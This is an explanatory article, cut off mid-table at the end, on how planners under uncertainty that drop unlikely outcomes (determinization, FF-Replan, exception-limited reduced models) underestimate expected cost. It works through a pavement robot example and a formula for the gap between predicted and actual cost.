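# How reduced models in planning under uncertainty can make an agent overly optimistic about risk

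## Planning towards a goal when actions can go wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out in advance what an agent, such as a robot, should do to reach a goal. Planning under uncertainty deals with actions that can turn out in more than one way. For example, a wheel may slip, a door may stick, or a connecting flight may leave early. A program could in principle find the best course by weighing every outcome of every action, but the computation is often too large, so many planners save time by ignoring some outcomes, usually the unlikely ones. The resulting plans may look more efficient and safer than they are.

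*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot that travels along a pavement beside a street. It may slide into the street, with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Suppose that the pavement has ten segments, that these probabilities apply to each segment, and that crossing a segment costs 1 at high speed and 3 at low speed. A slide adds 100 for recovery, after which the robot goes on to the next segment. The two probabilities come from the paper, while the costs and the number of segments are illustrative. The costs could stand for any quantity that adds up, such as seconds, energy or money.

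### The stochastic shortest path problem

The robot faces a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), in which it must reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost when actions have costs and uncertain outcomes. In the ordinary shortest path problem, a traveller picks roads on a map to minimise the distance to a destination. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the traveller instead picks a probability distribution over the next junctions at each junction. The ordinary problem is the special case in which every available distribution puts all its weight on a single junction. Eaton and Zadeh had already studied the problem in 1962, for a pursuer trying to intercept a randomly moving target. Later writers called it the first passage problem or transient programming, before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its present name.

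An SSP consists of:

- a finite set $S$ of states, each a description of the situation at one moment;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (every $s'$ with a probability above zero is an outcome of the action);
- a cost $C(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, positive everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero;
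- a start state $s_0$;
- a set $S_G$ of goal states, which the agent never leaves once it has arrived.

The pavement problem has 21 states: the ten segments, a matching spot in the street for each, and the goal at the far end. On the pavement the robot can choose high or low speed. In the street its only action is recovery, which costs 100 and leads with certainty to the next segment, or to the goal if the slide happened on the tenth. The street states are included partly because $C(s,a)$ does not depend on the action's outcome, so the cost of a slide has to be assigned to a separate state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis mention the alternative of replacing a cost that varies with the outcome by its average.

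The definition also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model, not of the system itself, so a modeller can usually satisfy the assumption by adding the relevant history to the state. For example, if one slide left the robot's wheels wet and made another slide more likely, the state would have to include whether the wheels are wet. Adding this information increases the number of states.

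### Policies and cost-to-go

A plan can be a list of actions when their outcomes are certain, but when outcomes depend on chance, the agent cannot know in advance which states it will pass through, and a list made for one run of events may be useless in another. The solution of an SSP is therefore a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives an action for each state. The pavement robot chooses between two speeds on each of ten segments, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies, such as "always fast" or "fast on the first five segments, slow on the rest".

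Policies can be compared by their cost-to-go. The cost-to-go of a policy from a state is the expected total cost of reaching the goal from that state by following the policy. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) uses the term *cost-to-go*, while *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) calls the same quantity a value function and writes it $V^\pi(s)$. It is always defined for a particular model, so the same policy has a different cost-to-go if the outcomes or their probabilities change.

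"Expected" here means averaged over all the ways a run can go, weighted by probability. This average can hide rare, large costs. A policy that costs 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,010 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 20. A policy that costs 20 every time has the same expected cost, so the two are equally good in an SSP.

### The Bellman equation

Trying out every policy would work for the pavement but not for much else. The standard method rests on an equation for the lowest achievable cost-to-go, $V^*(s)$:

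$$V^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

$V^*$ is zero at a goal state. At any other state, the total for each available action is its immediate cost plus the average of the lowest expected costs from the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The smallest total is the lowest expected cost from the present state, and the action that produces it is a best action there. The average includes all outcomes, even improbable ones.

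Written out for the robot on segment $i$, with $V^*(\text{street}_i)$ for the cost-to-go from the street beside that segment, the equation is

$$V^*(i) = \min\begin{cases}1 + 0.9\,V^*(i+1) + 0.1\,V^*(\text{street}_i) & \text{(high speed)}\\[2pt] 3 + 0.98\,V^*(i+1) + 0.02\,V^*(\text{street}_i) & \text{(low speed)}\end{cases}$$

together with $V^*(\text{street}_i) = 100 + V^*(i+1)$. Here $i+1$ means the goal when $i$ is the tenth segment.

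The robot never moves backwards, so one could start at the goal and work back segment by segment. But most problems contain loops, which put the unknown cost on both sides of the equation. Boutilier and colleagues use an office robot that tries to move to an adjacent room, succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose that the adjacent room is the goal and each attempt costs 1. The Bellman equation for the robot's current room is then $V^* = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1\,V^*$, which gives $V^* = 1/0.9$, or about 1.11. A computer can find this answer by value iteration. It guesses a cost for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, takes the results as new guesses, and repeats. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.1, 1.11, and so on, approaching $1/0.9$.

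Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that this works under two main conditions. There must be at least one proper policy, meaning one that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and every policy that is not proper must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. With finitely many actions, the Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and a single policy achieves the minimum expected cost from every state. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) sets up its robot problem with the same equation and the same two conditions.

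### Dead ends

Requiring a proper policy rules out something that matters in practice. A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached, whatever the agent does. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) separates this from a state that is a dead end only for a particular policy, where a different choice of actions would still get the agent home. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give an aeroplane crashing in a storm as an example of the catastrophes that a standard SSP cannot express. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the wider class of models to which SSPs belong.)

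An agent in a dead end keeps incurring action costs forever, so its cost-to-go is infinite. Any policy with even a tiny chance of ending there therefore has infinite expected cost. If no policy can avoid that chance, they all have infinite expected cost, and minimising it no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one.

Kolobov and colleagues discuss two repairs. When failure could cost human lives, as on Mount Everest, they maximise the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. When failure means a limited loss, such as missing a concert after buying the ticket, they assign a finite penalty $D$ to dead ends. This penalty can make a state that might still lead to the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, leading to a dead end with probability 0.99 and to the goal with probability 0.01. The state's expected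 cost is $1.01 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100.01$, which is more than the dead end's 100. Raising $D$ does not fix this in general, because the cost of the action can rise with it. They therefore let the agent give up and incur the penalty $D$ wherever the expected cost of continuing is $D$ or more.

The pavement problem has no dead ends. Recovery always succeeds, at a cost of 100, and every policy is proper. If a car could destroy the robot, the problem would have a dead end.

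### Why exact solutions are expensive

Solving an SSP takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. Each combination of the variables' values is a separate state, so $n$ yes-or-no variables give $2^n$ states. The full version of the office robot problem in Boutilier and colleagues has five locations, five levels of tidiness in a laboratory, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states. Twenty more yes-or-no facts, say about doors and lights, would bring the total to about 419 million, and a plain sweep of value iteration visits every one.

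No algorithm avoids this growth in all cases. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that, for problems in this compact form, deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Planning without chance is also hard. Boutilier and colleagues cite a proof by Bylander that it is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The reason for leaving out chance is therefore mostly practical, because planners for problems without chance are very fast on many of the problems people give them.

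Part of the reason is branching. Suppose an agent has already fixed its next ten actions. If each action has three possible outcomes, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of events, compared with one if each action has a single outcome. If the agent can also choose between two actions at every step, there are $6^{10}$ sequences, about 60 million, with three outcomes per action and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with one. The difference in work is even larger than these counts suggest, because when each action has only one outcome, a planner that wants any workable plan can stop as soon as one branch reaches the goal. When outcomes are uncertain, Boutilier and colleagues note, the planner must generally build the whole tree, since the value of an action depends on everything that might follow it.

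The number of possible sequences overstates the work of planning when many sequences pass through the same states. Ten segments allow 1,024 patterns of sliding and not sliding, but the pavement problem has only 21 states, and value iteration solves it immediately. Larger problems are harder because an additional outcome often makes new states reachable. Heuristic search methods avoid much of value iteration's wasted work by updating only the states that a promising policy can reach from the start. Their running time still depends heavily on the number of reachable states, as Pineda and Zilberstein observe, and removing outcomes directly reduces that number.

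### Replanning

An agent can also save work by putting off some of its planning until execution. It follows a partial plan until it reaches a state the plan does not cover, then computes a new plan from there. This is called replanning. An agent with a policy for the full model, which includes all outcomes and their true probabilities, never needs to replan because its policy covers every state it can enter.

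Doing this can save computation. An agent that plans in advance must prepare for all the outcomes, though only one will occur at each step. Once it has acted and seen the result, it can discard the other outcomes. In the tree with 59,049 sequences, a single observation leaves 19,683. An agent short of computing time may do better to plan a little, act, and plan again than to work out responses to thousands of events that will never happen.

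The approach became popular after a surprising competition result. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the planner that won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. Most entrants used methods built for problems with chance. FF-Replan instead removed chance from each problem, used a fast existing planner called FF to find a plan, and followed that plan until it reached an unexpected state, where it called FF again. A later version, which was not an official entry in the 2006 competition, also beat all the entrants on that competition's problems.

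FF-Replan's victory was partly due to the contest's rules. Planners had up to thirty attempts at each problem, and the organisers scored the fraction that reached the goal and the average number of actions in the successful ones. A disastrous attempt therefore counted the same as any other failure. FF-Replan also did especially well on block-stacking and parcel-delivery puzzles, where, as Yoon and colleagues explain, a failed action neither led to a dead end nor took the system far from the state it should have been in. Planning ahead for failures helps little in such problems, which explains why designers came to spend less effort on it.

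Replanning requires a state in which the agent can safely stop to compute and from which a good plan still exists. In a dead end, no amount of computing helps. Even when the goal is still reachable, a state is unsafe for replanning if pausing there is dangerous. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of an autonomous vehicle that misses a turn and computes a new route in the middle of an intersection. Their pavement robot is in a similar position if its plan covers only the pavement and it has to start computing after sliding into the street.

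## What a reduced model leaves out

A plan that covers only the pavement comes from a model in which the robot never slides. A designer builds this model by deleting the slide from the possible results of driving in the full model. The street states and the recovery cost of 100 remain, but no action leads to those states, so they don't affect the plan.

### The formal definition

A reduced model has the same states, actions, costs, start state and goals as the full model. Only the transition function differs. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the designer chooses a set $P(s,a)$ of outcomes to keep, which must contain at least one. The new probabilities are

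$$T'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\dfrac{T(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x \in P(s,a)} T(s,a,x)} & \text{if } s' \in P(s,a)\\[8pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The division rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Without it, the probabilities for high speed would sum to 0.9, and the Bellman equation would count the missing 0.1 as leading to a state with no further cost. After rescaling, each remaining outcome has the probability it would have in the full model given that none of the deleted outcomes occurred.

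For the pavement robot, high speed now leads to the next segment with probability $0.9/0.9 = 1$, and low speed with probability $0.98/0.98 = 1$. The two speeds differ only in cost, which is 1 for high speed and 3 for low speed, so the planner chooses high speed on all ten segments and calculates an expected total cost of 10.

Pineda and Zilberstein rescale the remaining probabilities proportionally, but their definition allows any positive probabilities that sum to one. A designer could, for example, add a deleted outcome's probability to that of the most similar remaining outcome.

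An action with three outcomes makes it easier to compare the main kinds of reduction. Suppose wet leaves cover the last segment before the goal, and the robot has only one action available there, which costs 1 per attempt. It reaches the goal with probability 0.6, spins its wheels without moving with probability 0.3, and slides into the street with probability 0.1. Recovery again costs 100 and takes it to the goal. In the full model the expected cost satisfies $V = 1 + 0.3\,V + 0.1 \times 100$, so $V = 11/0.7$, or about 15.7.

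### Keeping one outcome per action

Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps the most probable outcome of each action and deletes the rest. Driving on the leaf-covered segment therefore always reaches the goal in the reduced model, at a cost of 1.

There are other ways to choose the single outcome. Yoon and colleagues mention keeping the one that makes the most new facts true, on the assumption that an action's useful result is usually the one that changes something. They also warn that, for any such rule, it is easy to design problems it handles badly.

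The most-likely-outcome rule failed on a problem in the 2004 planning competition. In *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) describe Zeno Travel, in which an aircraft carries passengers between cities and boarding takes a random length of time. They modelled boarding as an action that succeeds with probability 1/20 and otherwise changes nothing. An agent only had to repeat the action until it worked, and there was no penalty for repeating it. But the most likely outcome of each try is that nothing changes, so in the determinized model no passenger ever boards and no plan exists. The version of FF-Replan that used this rule failed in all thirty attempts at the problem.

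### Letting the planner choose the outcome

All-outcomes determinization replaces each action with a separate action for each of its possible outcomes. On the leaf-covered segment, the planner can choose "drive and reach the goal", "drive and stay here" or "drive and slide into the street". Each costs 1 and always has the stated outcome. The planner chooses the first and again expects a cost of 1. In effect it has chosen the outcome, although the robot can only choose to drive and what happens next is random.

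This method does not quite fit the definition of a reduced model, because it changes the set of actions and keeps every outcome. It discards the probabilities and the fact that the three outcomes belong to one action.

The method does at least guarantee, as Yoon and colleagues point out, that the planner selects an action only if it begins some sequence of events that could reach the goal. The later version of FF-Replan, which used all outcomes, therefore succeeded in all thirty attempts at Zeno Travel. However, the planner treats a one-in-a-hundred chance the same as a near certainty.

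*Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) gives the example of a racing car that sometimes accelerates in a direction the driver did not intend. Even if the driver chooses not to accelerate, there is a small chance that the car will accelerate in any given direction. An all-outcomes planner may choose not to accelerate as a way of accelerating, because its plan relies on that unlikely outcome.

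Something similar probably happened in the competition's block-stacking problems. Moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, but a failed attempt to pick one up leaves it there after one. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the planner used this as a shortcut, which would explain why the all-outcomes version solved two problems in every attempt while the single-outcome version solved neither. Considering more actions does not always slow a planner down, though Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, note that all-outcomes determinization can waste computation on parts of a problem the agent is unlikely to visit.

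### Several primary outcomes and a limited number of exceptions

A designer can also keep more than one outcome and preserve their relative probabilities. Suppose the model of the leaf-covered segment keeps reaching the goal and spinning the wheels, and deletes only the slide. The probabilities become $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$ and $0.3/0.9 = 1/3$, and the expected cost is 1.5. The planner now accounts for any number of failed attempts, but still ignores the possibility of sliding into the street.

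In Pineda and Zilberstein's family of reduced models, each action has at most $l$ primary outcomes, which the model always includes. The model also includes the other outcomes, but it counts each occurrence of one as an exception and allows at most $k$ exceptions in a run.

To enforce this limit, the model has to keep track of how many exceptions are still possible. Since an SSP's state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, each state becomes a pair $(s,j)$, where $j$ is a counter that starts at $k$. The model then works as follows:

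- While $j$ is above zero, every outcome has its true probability. A primary outcome leaves the counter unchanged, and an exception lowers it by one.
- When $j$ is zero, the model deletes all exceptions and rescales the probabilities of the primary outcomes.

The 2014 and 2017 papers count up from 0 to $k$ instead, which gives the same model. With $l = 1$ and $k = 0$, the counter starts at zero, so the result is a single-outcome determinization. All-outcomes determinization is not in this family. The designer must still decide which outcomes are primary, so $l$ and $k$ do not completely determine the model.

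The following table compares these models on the leaf-covered segment. The robot has no choice of action there, so it behaves identically in every row, and all the differences come from the models.

| Model | Primary outcomes | Exceptions allowed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | all | no limit needed | 15.7 |
| Most-likely-outcome determinization | goal | 0 | 1 |
| All-outcomes determinization | planner picks one | none | 1 |
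| Two primary outcomes | goal, spinning wheels | 0 | 1.5 |
| One primary outcome, one exception | goal | 1 | 11.3 |
| Two primary outcomes, one exception | goal, spinning wheels | 1 | 15.7 |

The model with an expected cost of 11.3 allows for one spin or one slide, but not for a spin followed by a slide. The last model matches the full one because the robot can slide only once on the final segment.

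On the original ten-segment pavement, suppose that reaching the next segment is the only primary outcome of driving and that $k = 1$. The best policy in this model is to drive slowly until the first slide and fast from then on. Once the counter is at zero, no further slide can occur in the model, so there is no reason to drive slowly.

Pineda and Zilberstein's execution method prevents the robot from acting on the second half of this plan. When the counter reaches zero, the agent carries out one more action of the old plan while computing a new plan with the counter reset to $k$. Because the agent does not yet know where that action will end, the planner adds an artificial start state with a single free action that can lead to any of the possible results, including exceptions. The pavement robot would compute its new plan while recovering from the slide, then continue at low speed.

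This works without interruption only if the agent can compute a plan in the time one action takes. For cases where it can't, Pineda and Zilberstein describe a variant that plans during every action and acts on its best estimates so far.

Adding the counter makes the complete set of states larger. The pavement problem has 21 states in the full model and 42 state-counter pairs when $k = 1$. For most planners, the number that the agent can reach from the start matters more. With $k = 0$ the robot can reach only 11, the ten segments and the goal. With $k = 1$ it can reach 31, so this reduction makes the pavement problem harder than the original. The reduction saves work in larger problems, where each exception can lead to many new states and a low limit spares the planner from considering most combinations of exceptions.

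### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

FF is a classical planner, which means one for problems without chance. FF-Replan uses it in the following steps:

1. Before execution, it determinizes the problem and records which original action each deterministic action came from.
2. It calls FF to find a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal.
3. It simulates this sequence in the determinized model and stores each state on the way in a table, together with the action to take there.
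4. It executes the action for the current state and observes the state that actually follows.
5. If the table contains that state, it continues with the stored action. Otherwise it returns to step 2, and it stops when it reaches the goal.

Suppose that on the pavement FF plans high speed for all ten segments, and the robot slides on the fourth. The table has no entry for the street, so FF-Replan calls FF again and gets a plan to recover and then drive fast on the remaining six segments. Like the old plan, the new one doesn't allow for slides. FF-Replan determinizes the problem only once, so it would keep using the same model no matter how often the robot slid. Yoon and colleagues suggest adapting the determinization during execution as a possible improvement.

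Ten planners from seven research groups took part in the 2004 competition. FF-Replan's victory was surprising partly because the method is so simple, and Yoon and colleagues themselves call it a strawman with obvious shortcomings. The organisers had also anticipated planners of this kind and designed some of the problems to defeat them.

The choice of problems helps explain the result. Fourteen of the twenty were block-stacking and parcel-delivery puzzles that suit replanning. A block slipped onto the table with probability 0.25, and a truck ended up in the wrong city with probability 0.2, so the intended outcome was always the most likely one. In the results Yoon and colleagues report, the winning single-outcome version reached the goal in 360 of 420 attempts at these fourteen problems and in 54 of 180 attempts at the other six. Younes and colleagues also ranked the planners on those six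 alone, and FF-Replan was not among the top two.

In Tireworld, one of the six, the determinization removed the risk of a flat tyre. A car drives between locations and gets a flat with probability 0.15 on each move. Some locations have a spare, but they lie away from the shortest route, and a car with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck. Younes and colleagues calculated that the best policy, which makes detours to collect spares, succeeds with a probability of just over 0.57. A planner that ignores flat tyres has no reason to collect spares, so it takes the shortest route of nine moves, which succeeds with probability $0.85^9$, or about 0.23. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of its 30 attempts, also about 0.23.

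In a second version of Tireworld, the driver could call for roadside help, with a penalty equal to the reward for reaching the goal. FF-Replan reached the goal every time in this version but did not earn a positive score. The overall ranking counted negative scores on individual problems as zero, so a large loss on one problem did not reduce a planner's total.

Younes and colleagues concluded that adding random failures to a classical problem is not enough to make it an interesting test of planning under uncertainty. Only six problems were of other kinds, so FF-Replan's victory is weak evidence that replanning works well in general.

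### Other ways to simplify a planning problem

Besides deleting outcomes, another way to make a model smaller is to merge similar states. Suppose each state of the pavement problem also recorded the colour of the paving stones, which affects neither the costs nor the probabilities. Merging states that differ only in colour would keep every slide in the model, with its true probability and cost, and would not change the best policy. Merging states that differ in more important ways can introduce errors because it treats different situations as one, but the model may still contain every kind of accident.

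A planner can also limit how far ahead it looks. Trevizan and Veloso, in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, keep only the states that the agent can reach from its current state within $t$ actions. States exactly $t$ actions away become artificial goals, each with a terminal cost equal to the estimated cost of reaching the real goal from there. The agent solves this small problem, follows the policy until it reaches an artificial goal, and builds the next small problem from that state. It therefore takes at least $t$ actions before replanning, unless it reaches the real goal sooner.

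Short-sighted planning reduces the set of states but keeps all the outcomes of actions up to the edge of the reduced problem. Suppose $t = 2$ and the pavement robot is on segment 1. The artificial goals are segment 3 and the spot in the street beside segment 2. If the estimated remaining cost is zero everywhere, which is Trevizan and Veloso's default, the planner chooses low speed on segment 1 and high speed on segment 2. It includes the cost of recovering from a slide on segment 1 but omits that cost for segment 2, where recovery lies beyond the edge. The model still includes the slide on segment 2, with probability 0.1 at high speed. An estimated remaining cost of 100 from the spot in the street would be enough to make the planner choose low speed on both segments.

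Solving a short-sighted problem differs from stopping the calculation after $t$ actions. For the office robot that keeps trying to leave its room, looking one action ahead gives an expected cost of 1, and looking two ahead gives 1.1. A short-sighted problem with $t = 1$ gives the exact expected cost, about 1.11, because it includes both the room and the goal and doesn't limit the number of attempts. Trevizan and Veloso proved that, if the estimates at the edge are never too high, the short-sighted cost lies between the cost from looking $t$ actions ahead and the true lowest cost. They also describe a version that improves its estimates from one run to the next and eventually finds the lowest expected cost.

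Finally, a model may lack an outcome because nobody knew about it. If the designer doesn't know about a patch of ice on the pavement, the robot may plan exactly as it would with a reduced model and slide just as often, but the designer has no probability or cost for the slide. Pineda and Zilberstein distinguish research on such incomplete models from their own work, in which the designer leaves things out deliberately to save computation. A designer who deletes a known outcome still has the full model and can use it to calculate the expected cost of a plan made with the reduced model.

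## The gap between predicted and actual cost

A plan made with a reduced model therefore has two costs, one without the deleted outcomes and one with them. Saisubramanian (2019), in *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making*, warns that less accurate models may in extreme cases be catastrophic, because they make a problem look better than it is. Five quantities make this precise:

- The **predicted cost** is the cost of reaching the goal according to the reduced model that produced the plan.
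- The **actual cost** is the expected cost of the same behaviour under the full model, including everything the agent does after replanning.
- The **optimal cost** is the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves under the full model, $V^*(s_0)$.
- The **optimism gap** is the actual cost minus the predicted cost.
- The **regret** is the actual cost minus the optimal cost.

The gap measures how wrong the forecast was. Regret measures how much a better plan would have saved, so it can never be negative, whereas the gap can. The definitions give

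$$\text{gap} = \text{regret} + (\text{optimal cost} - \text{predicted cost}).$$

Pineda and Zilberstein showed that the agent's actual cost can be calculated exactly, even though its behaviour comes from a series of plans. If the reduced model allows no exceptions, then whenever the agent replans, it takes the action that the reduced model's best policy gives for its current state, so it follows one fixed policy overall. The actual cost is that policy's cost-to-go in the full model. If the reduced model allows $k$ exceptions, the same calculation works on the state-counter pairs.

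### The robot's two speeds

In the reduced model, the ten segments cost a total of 10 at high speed and 30 at low speed. In the full model, a segment at high speed costs 1 plus a 0.1 chance of a further 100, or 11 on average, and a segment at low speed costs 3 plus a 0.02 chance of a further 100, or 5 on average. The expected totals are therefore 110 and 50. Each segment's expected cost is independent of the speeds chosen on the others, so driving slowly throughout is optimal, with an expected cost of 50.

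The planner chooses high speed, which has a predicted cost of 10 and an actual cost of 110. Of the gap of 100, 60 is regret, the actual cost minus the optimal cost of 50. The remaining 40 is the optimal cost minus the predicted cost. No plan could have avoided that part, because no policy crosses the pavement at a cost below 50.

The better speed depends on $R$, the cost of recovering from a slide. A segment costs $1 + 0.1R$ at high speed and $3 + 0.02R$ at low speed, so high speed is better when $R$ is below 25. If $R = 20$, ten segments cost 30 at high speed and 34 at low speed. The reduced model therefore leads to the best policy, with zero regret, but the plan costs three times the 10 that the model predicted.

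When the recovery cost $R$ is above 25, the regret is $0.8R - 20$. At a recovery cost of 1,000, the fast plan costs 1,010 and the slow one 230, while the predicted cost stays at 10. Pineda and Zilberstein observe that plans from determinizations can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal plan, and this is true even in the simple pavement example, where the regret grows without limit as $R$ increases.

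Allowing one exception removes the regret and most of the gap. With replanning after each slide, the robot always drives slowly, and its actual cost is 50. The predicted cost is about 46.6. The remaining gap of 3.4 comes from the second and later slides, which the model excludes.

### An exact formula for the gap

Take a fixed policy $\pi$ that gives an action for every state, including states that the reduced model never reaches, and suppose that $\pi$ reaches the goal with probability 1 in both models. Let $V(s)$ be its cost-to-go in the full model and $V'(s)$ its cost-to-go in the reduced one. For the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$, define:

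- $q(s)$, the total probability of the dropped outcomes;
- $K(s)$, the mean of $V'$ over the states that the kept outcomes lead to;
- $L(s)$, the mean of $V'$ over the states that the dropped outcomes lead to.

Both means weight each outcome by its probability. In the reduced model, only kept outcomes occur, so

$$V'(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + K(s).$$

In the full model,

$$V(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V(s').$$

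Subtract the first equation from the second, and split each $V(s')$ into $V'(s')$ and the difference $V(s') - V'(s')$. The full model's average of $V'$ is $(1-q(s))K(s) + q(s)L(s)$, and taking away $K(s)$ leaves $q(s)\,(L(s)-K(s))$. Therefore

$$V(s) - V'(s) = q(s)\,\big(L(s)-K(s)\big) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\big(V(s')-V'(s')\big).$$

The gap at $s$ equals an error made at $s$ itself plus the average gap at the next state. Substituting the equation into itself again and again follows the agent along its run. The policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and the gap there is zero, so the leftover term vanishes and

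$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} q(s_t)\,\big(L(s_t)-K(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation covers runs of the policy in the full model, and a state without dropped outcomes contributes zero.

On the pavement at high speed, $q$ is 0.1. The kept outcome takes the robot to the next segment. The dropped outcome takes it to the street, where it incurs a cost of 100 before reaching the same next segment, so $L - K = 100$. Each segment therefore adds $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ to the gap, and ten segments add 100. At low speed each segment adds 2, so the gap is 20, the difference between the actual cost of 50 and the predicted cost of 30.

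The segment with wet leaves is a better test, since the robot may pass through the same state several times. If the model keeps only the outcome of reaching the goal, then $K = 0$. The dropped outcomes are spinning the wheels (probability 0.3, predicted cost-to-go 1) and sliding (probability 0.1, predicted cost-to-go 100), so $q(L-K) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.3$. Multiplying this by the average number of attempts, $1/0.7$, gives about 14.7, which matches the difference between the full model's cost of 15.7 and the predicted cost of 1.

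The formula assumes the designer rescales the kept probabilities in proportion. If the designer sets them another way, the error at $s$ is the full model's average of $V'$ over next states minus the reduced model's average. *Offline Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) proves the identity in that form for an agent that estimates a policy's cost from recorded data, and adds a term for errors in the costs themselves.

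### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a well-known related result in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from experience. It bounds the error in a policy's value when the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards only to a given precision. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 on efficient exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents a version that, like the formula above, breaks the difference in value down into errors at each step.

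The usual setting has rewards between 0 and 1 instead of costs, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. If the rewards are known exactly, the lemma gives

$$|V - V'| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest total difference between the two models' probabilities for one step. Deleting outcomes with total probability $q$ takes $q$ from some outcomes and gives it to others, so $\epsilon = 2q$. With $q = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 990, which is useless because no policy can have a value above 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to an assumption hidden in the usual proof, that the two models can drift apart by another $\epsilon$ at every step, even after the drift exceeds the whole of the probability. Their corrected bound comes to about 90.8 for the same numbers.

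The lemma's bound cannot be made smaller. In the example that proves this, one model stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, while the other moves with probability $\epsilon/2$ per step to a state with reward 0. The first is a reduced version of the second with the dead end deleted, so deleting a dead end can produce the largest error the lemma allows.

An SSP has no discount factor to limit how long errors accumulate. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the lemma for SSPs that holds only if $\epsilon$ times the largest predicted cost-to-go is at most twice the smallest action cost. On the pavement at high speed, the largest predicted cost-to-go is 109, from the street beside the first segment. The product is $0.2 \times 109 = 21.8$, far above the permitted 2, so the lemma does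 not apply. If the chance of a slide were 0.005, the condition would hold, the actual cost would be 15, and the lemma would cap it at 31.8.

Such bounds are meant for a model whose errors are unknown, and they limit the size of the gap without showing whether the predicted cost is too high or too low. A designer who deleted the outcomes knows exactly what the errors are, and can use the formula to find the direction of the gap.

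### Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic reductions

At each state, the sign depends on whether the predicted cost-to-go is higher after the dropped outcomes or after the kept ones. If $L$ exceeds $K$, as with the slide, dropping outcomes makes the policy's predicted cost too low. Designers often drop the costlier outcomes, although the definition of a reduced model doesn't require this.

When $L$ equals $K$, deleting the outcome does not change the cost, however likely the outcome was. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts very badly what the agent will see but gives every policy exactly the right value.

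Deleting an outcome can also make a policy's predicted cost too high. Suppose one segment of the pavement slopes downhill, and with probability 0.1 the robot coasts over the following segment as well. Dropping this outcome removes a saving of 1 at high speed and contributes $-0.1$ to the gap. In Zeno Travel, dropping the rare success of boarding made the predicted cost infinite, although the true cost was modest. Dropping a dead end instead keeps the predicted cost finite while the actual cost is infinite. The formula covers neither infinite case, because it requires the policy to reach the goal in both models.

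A reduced model can overestimate cost in some states and underestimate it in others. These errors can cancel over a run, so the predicted total can be correct even when the model is wrong about individual states.

### A choice between two actions

Pineda and Zilberstein have a small example in which the reduction changes the agent's choice. The agent takes action A or action B once, at a cost of 1, and then pays a further amount to reach the goal. After A that amount is 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. After B it is 5 or 95 with equal probability. In the full model A costs $1 + 9 + 10 = 20$ and B costs $1 + 2.5 + 47.5 = 51$. (Their proof gives 19 for A, apparently leaving out the action's own cost.)

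| Outcomes kept for A | Outcomes kept for B | Predicted cost of A | Predicted cost of B | Choice | Actual cost | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | both | 20 | 51 | A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
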